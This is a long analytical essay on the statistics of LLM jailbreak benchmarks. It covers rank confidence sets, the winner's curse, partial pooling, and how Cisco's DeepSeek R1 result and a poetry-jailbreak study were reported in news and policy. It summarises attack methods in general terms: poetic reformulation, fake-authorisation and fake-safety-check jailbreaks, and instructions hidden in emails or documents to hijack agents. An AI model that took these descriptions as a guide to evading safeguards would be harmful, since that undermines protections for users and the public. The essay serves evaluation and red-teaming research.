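A corrected list of pairs doesn't directly show how uncertain a model's position is. A *rank confidence set* does. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, developed a general method for building one. For a single model in a ranking of 25, with rank 1 for the highest attack success rate, it works as follows:

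1. Compare the model with each of the other 24, with a correction for 24 comparisons.
2. Count the models with significantly higher rates. The best possible rank is one more than this number.
3. Count the models with significantly lower rates. The worst possible rank is 25 minus this number.

The Bonferroni cut-off for 24 comparisons is 0.05/24, or 0.0021. By either Fisher's test or the exact McNemar test, no model has a significantly higher rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nine have significantly lower rates. Its rank is therefore between 1 and 16. The set of ranks for gpt-oss-120b runs from 2 to 24, so the results barely narrow down its position.

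Such a set has 95% coverage for a model the reader chose in advance. A reader who looks up whichever model came first needs sets that cover all 25 true ranks at once, which requires correcting for all 300 pairwise comparisons.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Rank set, model chosen in advance | Rank set, all 25 models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 of 20 | 1 to 16 | 1 to 17 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 17 of 20 | 1 to 21 | 1 to 21 |
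| gpt-oss-120b | 10 of 20 | 2 to 24 | 1 to 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 to 25 | 5 to 25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 20 | 17 to 25 | 13 to 25 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 of 20 | 20 to 25 | 17 to 25 |

These sets use Fisher's test, and all of them stay the same under the form of Holm's procedure that also guards against errors about which model is higher. In the last column's analysis, the sets for 17 of the 25 models include rank 1, so the test can't identify the most vulnerable model.

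Resampling the poems and ranking the models again each time does not give a reliable range of ranks when several true success rates are close together. Mogstad and colleagues show that the coverage of this bootstrap falls towards zero as more models tie. The bootstrap would be especially misleading for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 100% in every resample and so never falls below a tie for first. Mogstad and colleagues' general method relies on a large-sample approximation that also fails at 0% and 100%. For vote counts, *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that uses exact tests and Holm's procedure and is valid at any sample size. The sets above use the same approach.

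Rank sets can also be narrow. Mogstad and colleagues found that international school test rankings were fairly reliable at the top and bottom, but rankings of American neighbourhoods by social mobility were much less reliable. One housing experiment had helped families move to neighbourhoods in the top third by estimated mobility, but these neighbourhoods did not have significantly higher mobility than the others.

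The width of a rank set depends on what the analyst treats as a sample. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) ranked 15 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. The models' ranks were clearly distinct when the analysis treated every answer as a separate observation. But the same scores gave overlapping rank sets when it treated the subjects as a sample of possible subjects, and three different models could have been fourth. A safety ranking that should hold for new kinds of harm likewise needs an analysis that treats kinds of harm as the sample, and the 20 poems cover only four kinds.

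### Rankings checked while a test is running

The corrections so far assume that the tester looks at the results only once. People often check a leaderboard as results come in, then stop when the order looks clear or continue when two models are close.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured the effect of repeated checking by simulating six models of equal ability on 2,000 questions. They built ordinary rank sets with Holm's procedure and checked them 200 times during each run. At least one set was wrong at some point in 30% of runs with the exact McNemar test and in 51% with a normal approximation, instead of the intended 5%. With a single planned check, both methods stayed below 5%.

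The alternative is *anytime-valid*, meaning that the 5% limit applies to all the checks combined. For each ordered pair of models, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and, on each question, bets that the first model will outscore the second. If the first model is not better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's wealth is unlikely to grow large. Large wealth is therefore evidence that the first model is better. The method discards any ordering of the models that contradicts this evidence, and reports only what the remaining orderings have in common. In the simulation, it was wrong in 1.6% of runs.

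The method can also save computation, because testing of a model can stop once its position is clear enough. Settling which of 395 models were in the top three on MMLU took 6.2% of the full evaluation. But the method needs many questions. With the default bets and an open-ended stream of questions, a model that outscored another on all 20 of 20 requests would bring the gambler's wealth to about 685, while the simplest version of the method requires a wealth of 12,000 to declare a difference among 25 models.

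*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) presents another method, which gives rank intervals that stay valid after each repeat of a benchmark. In the paper's experiments, its intervals were the narrowest among the methods that kept the intended coverage.

### The winner's curse

A model reaches the top of a ranking partly because of its true rate and partly because of luck in which requests were tested. The highest of many noisy scores therefore tends to be higher than that model's true rate, an effect called the *winner's curse*.

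Suppose eight models all have a true attack success rate of 90%, and each is tested on its own random sample of 20 requests. The highest of the eight scores averages 98%, and about 65% of the time at least one model scores 100%. The lowest score is also partly due to luck, and this error is more dangerous because a buyer may use that score to choose a safe model. If four models each have a true rate of 5%, there is an 83% chance that at least one scores 0 of 20.

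Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of the effect on 14 public rankings of language models. They drew many random samples smaller than the full set of tasks, ranked the models again on each, and measured how far the winner's score in a sample exceeded that model's score on all the tasks. They then scaled this excess down to estimate its size on the full benchmark.

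On SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 systems tied for first at 79.2%, which the correction reduced to 78.3%. In 2025 the top score on that benchmark rose 13 times, and 7 of those rises were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. The largest corrections, 3.1 and 3.9 points, were on two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each, the same number as Cisco's requests. Under the paper's approximation, the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

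To check the method, they ranked the models on one half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The winners' scores were too high by 2.4 points on average before the correction and off by 0.7 points after it. They warn that the correction can leave some bias or overcorrect when the true differences are about as large as the noise.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the 20 poems is the same in every resample, so the correction can't detect any luck in it. Splitting the poems into two halves avoids this problem but leaves only ten in each.

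### Changes in rank on 1,200 requests

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first on the 20 hand-written poems and seventh on the 1,200 machine-written ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium has the highest attack success rate on the larger set, 77.2%, compared with Gemini's 66.7%. Qwen3-32B rises from a tie for 13th to 5th, and Qwen3-Max falls from a tie for 5th to 12th.

Even so, the two rankings are similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. All 25 new ranks lie inside the joint rank sets computed for all models from the 20 poems. The small test separated the strongest and weakest groups well enough but could not determine individual ranks.

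The winner's curse alone can't explain Gemini's fall. Suppose the 20 requests had been a random sample from the 1,200, and take each model's rate on the larger set as its true rate. The chance that any of the 25 models would score 20 of 20 is then at most 1.5%. If the models' results were independent, the top score would average about 86%, although no model's true rate exceeds 77.2%, so selecting the highest score would overstate that model's rate by at least 9 points on average. The real overstatement would be smaller because the models share the requests, which makes their scores rise and fall together.

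The average over all 25 models also fell, from 62% to 43%. Choosing the winner after the test can't affect that average, so this 19-point drop reflects the different requests, including any selection of the poems. Gemini's rate fell by 33 points. The extra 14 points could be luck on the first set, or switching to machine-written poems may weaken the attack more on Gemini than on other models. The published totals can't separate these explanations, but testing a second set of hand-written poems, made and selected in the same way, could.

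### Partial pooling instead of corrections

Some statisticians would not correct for multiple comparisons at all. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that the real problem is estimating each quantity separately, as if the others contained no information about it. Corrections leave the estimates unchanged and widen the intervals. A *hierarchical model* instead treats the true values as draws from a common population and moves each estimate towards the population average, moving noisier estimates further. This is called *partial pooling*.

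They also question the purpose of corrections. Two real models almost never have exactly equal rates, so a finding that they differ is almost never strictly false. The errors that matter are getting the direction wrong and overstating the size, and partial pooling reduces both by pulling exaggerated estimates toward the average. Their example is a programme for premature babies at eight sites. Its effect was significant at seven sites without correction, at six with Benjamini–Hochberg and at five with Bonferroni. The hierarchical model pulled the estimates closer together, without the wider intervals that Bonferroni requires.

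A simple version for attack success rates assumes that the models' true rates follow a beta distribution. Fitting one to the mean and spread of the 25 poetry scores gives roughly Beta(1.03, 0.63), which has the same effect as adding 1.03 unsafe and 0.63 safe responses to every model's results. The estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from 100% to 97%, the estimate for GPT-5 nano rises from 0% to 5%, and the estimate for gpt-oss-120b barely changes, from 50% to 51%. The adjustments are small because the 25 models differ so much that the population average poorly predicts any one model's rate.

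Every model answered the same number of poems, so pooling moves each estimate the same fraction of the way to the average and leaves the order unchanged. The pooled estimates are more moderate, and an analyst can use them to calculate the probability that one model's rate is higher than another's, but they don't settle which model is first. Pooling can help more when test sizes differ. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends a similar model to reduce the noise from tasks with few questions.

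The main risk of partial pooling is misjudging models whose true rates are extreme. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would almost always score 0 of 20 and receive the same 5% estimate as GPT-5 nano, about 50 times too high. Partial pooling reduces the average error across all models but can increase it for the extreme ones, which may be the models a safety test is meant to find.

The assumption that all the models come from one population may also be wrong. Bisconti and colleagues describe their scores as bimodal, with some models well defended and others highly vulnerable. If there are two groups, pulling a well-defended model towards the overall average of 62% makes little sense. An analyst could instead pool by developer, which would pull GPT-5 nano towards OpenAI's average of 26%. That may be more reasonable, but the result then depends on how the analyst groups the models.

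I would use pooling alongside the corrected comparisons, with the raw counts in the same table so that readers can apply a different model.

### Reporting tiers

A test too small to rank 25 models individually can still sort them into groups. After a Bonferroni correction for all 300 pairwise comparisons, each of the four models with the lowest scores in the poetry study (0% to 10%) differs significantly from each of the 12 with the highest (75% to 100%). The nine models in between don't clearly belong to either group. This grouping is less precise than a ranking from 1 to 25, but the data support it for requests like the 20 tested.

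Khosravi and Huo use a more formal definition, which places a model in tier 2 if at least one model is significantly above it, in tier 3 if a tier 2 model is significantly above it, and so on. Applying this rule to the 66 significant pairs gives only two tiers, with 17 models in the more vulnerable one and 8 in the other. Xu and colleagues use another formal definition, which groups neighbouring models whose rank intervals share at least one position.

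Readers may think that models in the same tier are equal, but the first of those two tiers includes both Gemini 2.5 Pro at 100% and gpt-oss-120b at 50%. Tiers also depend on the confidence level. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading tier of Xu and colleagues has 13 systems when they use 80% intervals and 29 when they use 99% intervals. A report should therefore state the confidence level and the rule for forming tiers along with the tiers themselves.

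A very large test, by contrast, can separate models whose differences are too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest choosing a margin, such as two percentage points, and giving two models different ranks only if the difference between them is significantly larger than the margin.

### Are smaller models safer?

Bisconti and colleagues write that smaller models "consistently refuse more often" than larger ones from the same developer. Their main example is the GPT-5 family, in which GPT-5 responded unsafely to two of the 20 poems, GPT-5 mini to one and GPT-5 nano to none.

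Those three unsafe responses provide very little evidence. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.49 for two successes against none. If the three models were equally safe, the three unsafe responses would fall among them in exactly this order one time in nine. With several model families in the table, at least one such sequence is unsurprising.

The 1,200 machine-written poems provide a much better test. On these poems, the attack success rates are 6.1% for GPT-5, 3.7% for GPT-5 mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 nano. Both gaps are significant (p = 0.006 and p = 0.0005, treating the results as independent samples), so the smaller models in this family did comply less often with these requests.

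Smaller models did not have lower attack success rates in every family. The study reports similar trends for Claude and Grok, but on the 20 poems Claude Opus 4.1 had a lower rate than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Grok 4 had a lower rate than Grok 4 Fast. On the larger set, gpt-oss-20b complied with 23.3% of requests and the larger gpt-oss-120b with 8.9%. Qwen3-32B complied with 69.1% and the larger Qwen3-Max with 55.4%. The three Gemini 2.5 models had rates within two percentage points of each other.

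The researchers suggest that small models may fail to understand the harmful request hidden in a poem, or may refuse when a prompt is unusual. They say both ideas need further testing, and note that low attack success rates across the Claude models count against a fixed link between capability and vulnerability. Models in one family can differ in safety training as well as size, so even a consistent trend wouldn't show that size was the cause.

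Claims based on thresholds are fragile too. The study reports 13 models above 70% and five below 35%, but its table shows 12 and four. Three models scored exactly 70% and two exactly 35%, so a different answer to a single poem would move any of them across the threshold.

The evidence is stronger for the study's claim that a model's developer predicts its vulnerability better than its size does. On the 1,200 poems, average attack success rates by developer ranged from 5.2% for Anthropic to 72.0% for DeepSeek, with OpenAI at 8.7%. These gaps are far larger than sampling error in the requests could produce, although each average covers only two to five models.

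## How extreme rates reach news and policy

Cisco published its test of DeepSeek R1 on a Friday, and by Sunday evening Fortune had reported that the model failed every test. Later in 2025, the result became part of a case for banning DeepSeek in the United States. These accounts repeated the 100% figure but left out much of what a reader needs to interpret it.

### From Cisco's post to the headlines

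The summary at the top of Cisco's post states that the team used 50 random prompts from HarmBench. It gives R1's 100% attack success rate but not the other models' rates, which appear in a chart further down. A journalist who read only the summary would not have seen Llama's 96%.

Early news stories mostly reported that the test used 50 prompts. *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025), in Fortune, described them as common "jailbreak" prompts, but they were plain harmful requests, and Cisco's algorithm searched for the jailbreaks. The story compares DeepSeek only with o1-preview, the most resistant model in the test. *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found* (Tangermann), on the website Futurism, gave the score as zero out of 50. Its headline refers to every security test, although the result came from one attack on one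 benchmark.

Other outlets kept more of the detail. SecurityWeek named the benchmark and gave the range of 36% to 96% for the models between o1 and R1. It also wrote that all the jailbreak attempts had succeeded, but Cisco had counted requests, not attempts. Gizmodo reported Llama's 96% alongside o1's rate of about a quarter. CX Today concluded from the chart that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o.

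Some details were changed or omitted when the rates were repeated. TechRadar attributed GPT-4o's 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a name that mixes GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Wccftech credited Adversa, another security company, with 50 tests of DeepSeek that were probably Cisco's. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek* (2025), which tests DeepSeek's models in Chinese, repeats the 100% in its abstract without giving the number of requests.

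Cisco sells protection against the weakness it reported. It ends its summary by recommending third-party guardrails, and its test used a method similar to the one in its AI Defense product. The 50 successes are still real, and Cisco did publish the chart that weakens its contrast between R1 and the other models. But a commercial interest can affect which model a company tests, which attack it uses and which comparison it puts in the summary, and a confidence interval doesn't account for those choices.

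### The figure in policy documents

The clearest policy use of the result is in *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. It cites Cisco's finding that DeepSeek failed to block a single harmful prompt, but omits the number of prompts. It then states that GPT-4o blocked 86% of harmful prompts and Gemini 64%, but those are the attack success rates. GPT-4o blocked 14% and Gemini 36%.

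The mistake turns a gap of 14 percentage points between R1 and GPT-4o into one of 86. It also makes GPT-4o look safer than o1-preview, which blocked 74% of attacks, the most of any model tested. Reporting counts might have prevented the mistake, since "the attack worked on 43 of 50 requests" is hard to reverse by accident. An interval would not have, because the mistake was reading an attack success rate as a block rate.

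The article recommends that the president declare DeepSeek a significant threat to national security and ban it under the law that Congress passed to address TikTok. The jailbreak result is only one of its grounds, which also include Chinese intelligence law, the storage of user data in China and weak encryption.

Official documents that call for restrictions rely on different evidence. In April 2025, a House Select Committee on China report on DeepSeek recommended a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models. Its four findings concern user data, censorship, the copying of American models and export-controlled chips, and its main text gives no attack success rate. At a House hearing the same month, Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, described the security risks of Chinese models as hidden backdoors and propaganda. He also argued that Washington's first reaction to DeepSeek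 had relied on the company's own account of its models, and asked for a government team that could analyse foreign models quickly.

The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, rated the threat from DeepSeek's products as high in its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), citing data sent to China, Chinese law and security flaws in the company's apps. The warning exempts DeepSeek's open-source models if an organisation runs them locally, without contact with DeepSeek's servers. Running R1 locally does not make it harder to jailbreak, so the exemption makes sense only if jailbreaks were not the agency's concern. According to the warning, ten countries and territories had acted against DeepSeek's products by April 2025, for reasons of national security and data protection.

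In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, seven members of the U.S. Senate (2025) made a claim closer to Cisco's. They wrote that R1 produces potentially harmful content "at higher rates than peer American models". Their source was a Wall Street Journal article, and they gave no rates.

The following January, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) sent the same department a letter asking for rules on Chinese models and citing a test by the security company CrowdStrike. In that test, R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on topics politically sensitive in China. The letter gives no starting rate, so the increase could have been from 2% to 3%, for example, or from 40% to 60%.

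Percentages other than attack success rates also lose their context. According to an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, DeepSeek's chatbot alters or suppresses its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), refers instead to "More than 85% of DeepSeek's responses", which a reader could easily take to mean 85% of everything the chatbot writes.

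### From 50 successes to a ban

Cisco's post and the CSIS article together contain an argument with five steps:

1. The attack worked on all 50 requests.
2. R1 therefore lacks safeguards.
3. The way DeepSeek developed the model caused this.
4. R1 is less safe than its rivals.
5. Governments should restrict its use.

If the responses were judged correctly, the count of 50 is sound and supports Cisco's conclusion that R1 lacks robust guardrails, at least against this kind of attack. CSIS goes further and writes that DeepSeek "has no safety guardrails". But in the poetry study, R1 gave safe responses to 87% of the 1,200 MLCommons prompts in plain prose, so it does seem to have safeguards that work against direct requests, though they fail when someone tries to get around them.

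The test can't establish why every attack succeeded, because 50 successes in 50 attempts are consistent with all of the proposed explanations. Cisco suspects DeepSeek's cheap training methods, and a Cisco executive said that the 100% "tells you that there's a trade-off", according to TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*. CSIS instead blames the Chinese Communist Party's desire for speed and influence. A commenter on Cisco's post suggested that DeepSeek had put little or no emphasis on safety.

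The other models' results are also evidence against a simple link between high attack success rates and reasoning training, one of the methods Cisco names. The only other reasoning model in the test, o1-preview, had the lowest attack success rate, while Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, had one of 96%.

The claim that R1 is less safe than its rivals holds for o1-preview, Claude and Gemini after any correction for multiple comparisons, less firmly for GPT-4o, and not at all for Llama. It also depends on the attack, because R1 was not a special case for an attacker able to fine-tune the model, or train it further. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), published three days after Cisco's post, reported that R1's guardrails are easily removed, as are those of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, which customers can fine-tune.

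The decision to restrict R1 depends on things that an attack success rate doesn't measure, such as who would be harmed and whether the restriction would help. Banning R1 from government devices keeps officials' data off Chinese servers, but it doesn't stop a criminal from downloading the model. Jailbreak rates matter more to a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public, because some users will try to misuse it.

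CSIS also suggests that other governments could prohibit any model that fails to take safety into account. A rule like that needs a threshold. On Cisco's test, a threshold that excludes R1 but allows Llama 3.1 would have to lie between 96% and 100%, a difference of only two requests.

### Poetry, regulators and critics

Developers can use benchmark results to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act or follow its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In the poetry study, Bisconti and colleagues argue that this practice assumes a model behaves much the same when the wording of a request changes modestly. If verse is enough to defeat refusals, benchmark scores overstate how safe a model is in real use. They conclude that regulators also need stress tests with varied styles and framings.

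The 1,200 paired prompts support the main point even without the hand-written poems, but some of the details are weaker. The paper cites no provision of the Act or the Code that makes the assumption it criticises. The authors also tell regulators that a change of style can reduce refusal rates "by an order of magnitude", but the average share of safe responses fell from 92% in prose to 57% in verse, a factor of 1.6. For the worst-affected model, it fell by less than a factor of four. The attack success rate rose about fivefold on average, and more than tenfold for only two of the 25 models. The authors object to frameworks that rely on point estimates, but their own tables give point estimates without intervals.

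The study's prompts also match the Code only loosely. The study assigns each MLCommons category to one of the Code's systemic risks, putting violent crime under cyber offence and defamation under harmful manipulation. For loss of control, it finds only a partial match with privacy and a weak one with intellectual property, so nearly all of its evidence on that risk comes from four hand-written poems.

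The paper also contains a slip similar to the one in the CSIS article. Its text gives the Claude models' attack success rates as 45% to 55%, but its results table lists 10%, 35% and 45%. The 55% matches Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of *safe* responses.

Some press coverage was vaguer than the paper. DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) reports a surprisingly high success rate without giving a number. It names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together as models that poems can confuse, although on the 1,200 machine-written poems the average rate was 66% for Google's models and 5% for Anthropic's. The article adds a detail from co-author Federico Pierucci, who said that the team wrote the first 20 poems themselves and that these were the most effective. This could mean that they wrote only 20 and did not pick the best from a larger batch, but the remark is too brief to be sure.

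The researchers withheld the study's poems for safety reasons. The security expert Bruce Schneier criticised this decision in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* and wrote that they should release their data. He later added a link to a rebuttal of the paper.

A commenter on his post relayed a harsher charge from the AI critic David Gerard, who regards the paper as marketing. The commenter noted that most of the authors are associated with DEXAI, a company that sells services related to AI ethics, but was not ready to accuse them of bad faith. Seven of the ten authors list DEXAI as an affiliation, so the same question of commercial interest applies to this study as to Cisco's.

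Publishing a table of the 500 labels, one for each poem and model, would meet part of Schneier's demand without revealing any harmful text. It would also let other researchers run the paired tests that the published totals don't allow.

### The US government's own tests

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published its own comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528 (a later version of R1), responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under "a common jailbreaking technique", compared with 8% for the American models. The announcement does not name the technique or the judge, or give the number of requests or an interval.

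The gap is so wide that its direction hardly depends on the sample size. With only 50 requests on each side, the counts would be 47 and 4, and Newcombe's 95% interval for the difference would run from 71 to 92 percentage points. The American models are also compared with the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, a choice that favours DeepSeek.

NIST also reports that AI agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Ratios are much less stable than differences when one of the rates is close to zero. In the example with 50 requests, 94% is about 12 times 8%. But the exact interval for the 8% (4 successes in 50) is 2.2% to 19.2%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to more than 40. If the American models had scored 0%, the ratio would have been infinite.

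Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* nevertheless included the multiple. It also quoted Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win more support for a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices. LaHood was referring to the report as a whole, not to the jailbreak rate.

The government had an interest in the outcome too. The president's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary said the report showed American AI "dominates".

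The next year, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave much more information about the method used to test another Chinese model, which is open-weight. For the hijacking test, CAISI used a development set to pick the best of 31 published attacks for each combination of model, task and route of attack, then measured the success rate on a separate test set.

The separate data prevent a form of the winner's curse. Suppose that 31 attacks each have a true success rate of 10% and a tester tries all of them on 30 scenarios. If the results are independent, the best attack will score about 22% on average, more than twice its true rate. Measuring the chosen attack again on new scenarios removes this bias. For another test, which used 30 malicious cyber requests, the assessment states that CAISI selected the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model, but not whether it used different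 requests to select and to score. If it used the same ones, the resulting rates are probably too high. Even so, GLM-5.2 complied with a low percentage of the requests.

None of the published hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI's chart of these results shows uncertainty as bars of one standard error. Even at moderate rates, such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time. At 0% the bar has no height, because the estimated standard error is zero. The test covered all 12 combinations of four malicious tasks and three routes of attack (emails, calendar events and documents). If the scenarios within each combination always succeed or fail together, the test has only 12 independent observations, and the one-sided upper bound on the success rate is 22%.

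The same problem appears in a table of ability scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all 30 competition mathematics problems, and CAISI reports its score as "100.0 ± 0.0". Another model's score in the same row, 99.5 ± 0.5, is consistent with seven tries at each problem and 209 correct answers in 210, treating every try as independent. If GPT-5.5 also had seven tries at each problem, its 210 correct answers in 210 give an exact interval of 98.3% to 100% for these problems. For similar problems outside the test, the sample size is only 30, and the interval is 88.4% to 100%.

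GLM-5.2's record also shows how narrow a boundary result can be. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new hijacking attacks, the model resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits without a stated malicious purpose. All ten tasks were on the same browser component, and even if they were independent, the sample is so small that the model's true refusal rate on such tasks could be as high as 26%.

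Open and closed models are also hard to compare because the test conditions can differ. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights, but it tested the closed models with the filters that their developers add for the public. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the 2025 evaluation also used locally run weights, which is possible only for open-weight models. Running the weights locally is a sensible way to measure what an attacker can do with a downloaded model, but it doesn't show how well the developer's own service would resist the same attack.

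### 0% and 100% for the same model

The same model can have attack success rates of both 0% and 100%. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official interface for *Security Stress Test* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI. Their requests concerned weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every request they made directly, an attack success rate of 0%.

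The team then tried three attacks that required little skill. A jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded every time without changes. An attack that invents a user with special authorisation succeeded 99.6% of the time, as did one that makes the model's response appear to have already passed a safety check. The team estimates the effort at 15, 45 and 150 minutes. Success rates within single subject areas ranged from 98% to 100%.

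DeepSeek could truthfully advertise the 0% while a critic published the equally true 100%. A reader who saw only one of these rates would get the wrong idea of the model. A larger sample would not help, because the two rates come from different attacks.

FAR.AI's report gives no sample sizes or intervals, but its pooled rate of 99.6% requires at least 223 responses, because one failure in 222 or fewer rounds to 99.5% or less. If the team used at least 223 different requests in every test, the exact 95% interval for the 100% rate begins no lower than 98.4%, and the interval for the 0% rate ends no higher than 1.6%. Sampling error would then be tiny compared with the effect of the attack.

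### How much evidence a decision needs

Much of the case against DeepSeek's safeguards holds up despite these criticisms. The largest gaps in Cisco's test remain after every correction. The CAISI and FAR.AI tests also found very high attack success rates, though they are not replications of Cisco's test because they used later DeepSeek models, different requests and different attacks.

The House committee has proposed rules that cover all Chinese models, but the evidence for such broad rules is much weaker. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be potentially more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. A low rate in one test also doesn't show that American models are safe in general. In 2026, Cisco tested 15 closed models with attacks over several turns of conversation, and the success rates ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. The success rate against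 Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.1% with single prompts to 73.4% with longer conversations, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Regulators and buyers often have to act before anyone has done a thorough study, and the precision they need depends on the decision. A company choosing a customer service chatbot in February 2025 could reasonably have rejected R1 on Cisco's result alone. R1's true attack success rate on HarmBench was almost certainly above 90%, other models did much better, and the company would have lost little by choosing one of them. A national ban affects far more people and is harder to reverse, so it needs stronger evidence.

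Urgency is also a poor excuse when better evidence is easy to get. Running the full HarmBench set would have cost Cisco little, and checking whether GPT-4o had blocked 86% of the requests or 14% would have been easy.

There is still little official guidance on reporting uncertainty. The closest thing to it is the NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues on intervals for benchmark scores. CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro's abilities also offers some examples to follow. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, gave 95% intervals for overall ability, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

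None of these CAISI publications includes a rule for rates of exactly 0% or 100%. If a rule had required exact intervals for these rates, the entry "100.0 ± 0.0" for 30 mathematics problems would have been "88.4% to 100%".
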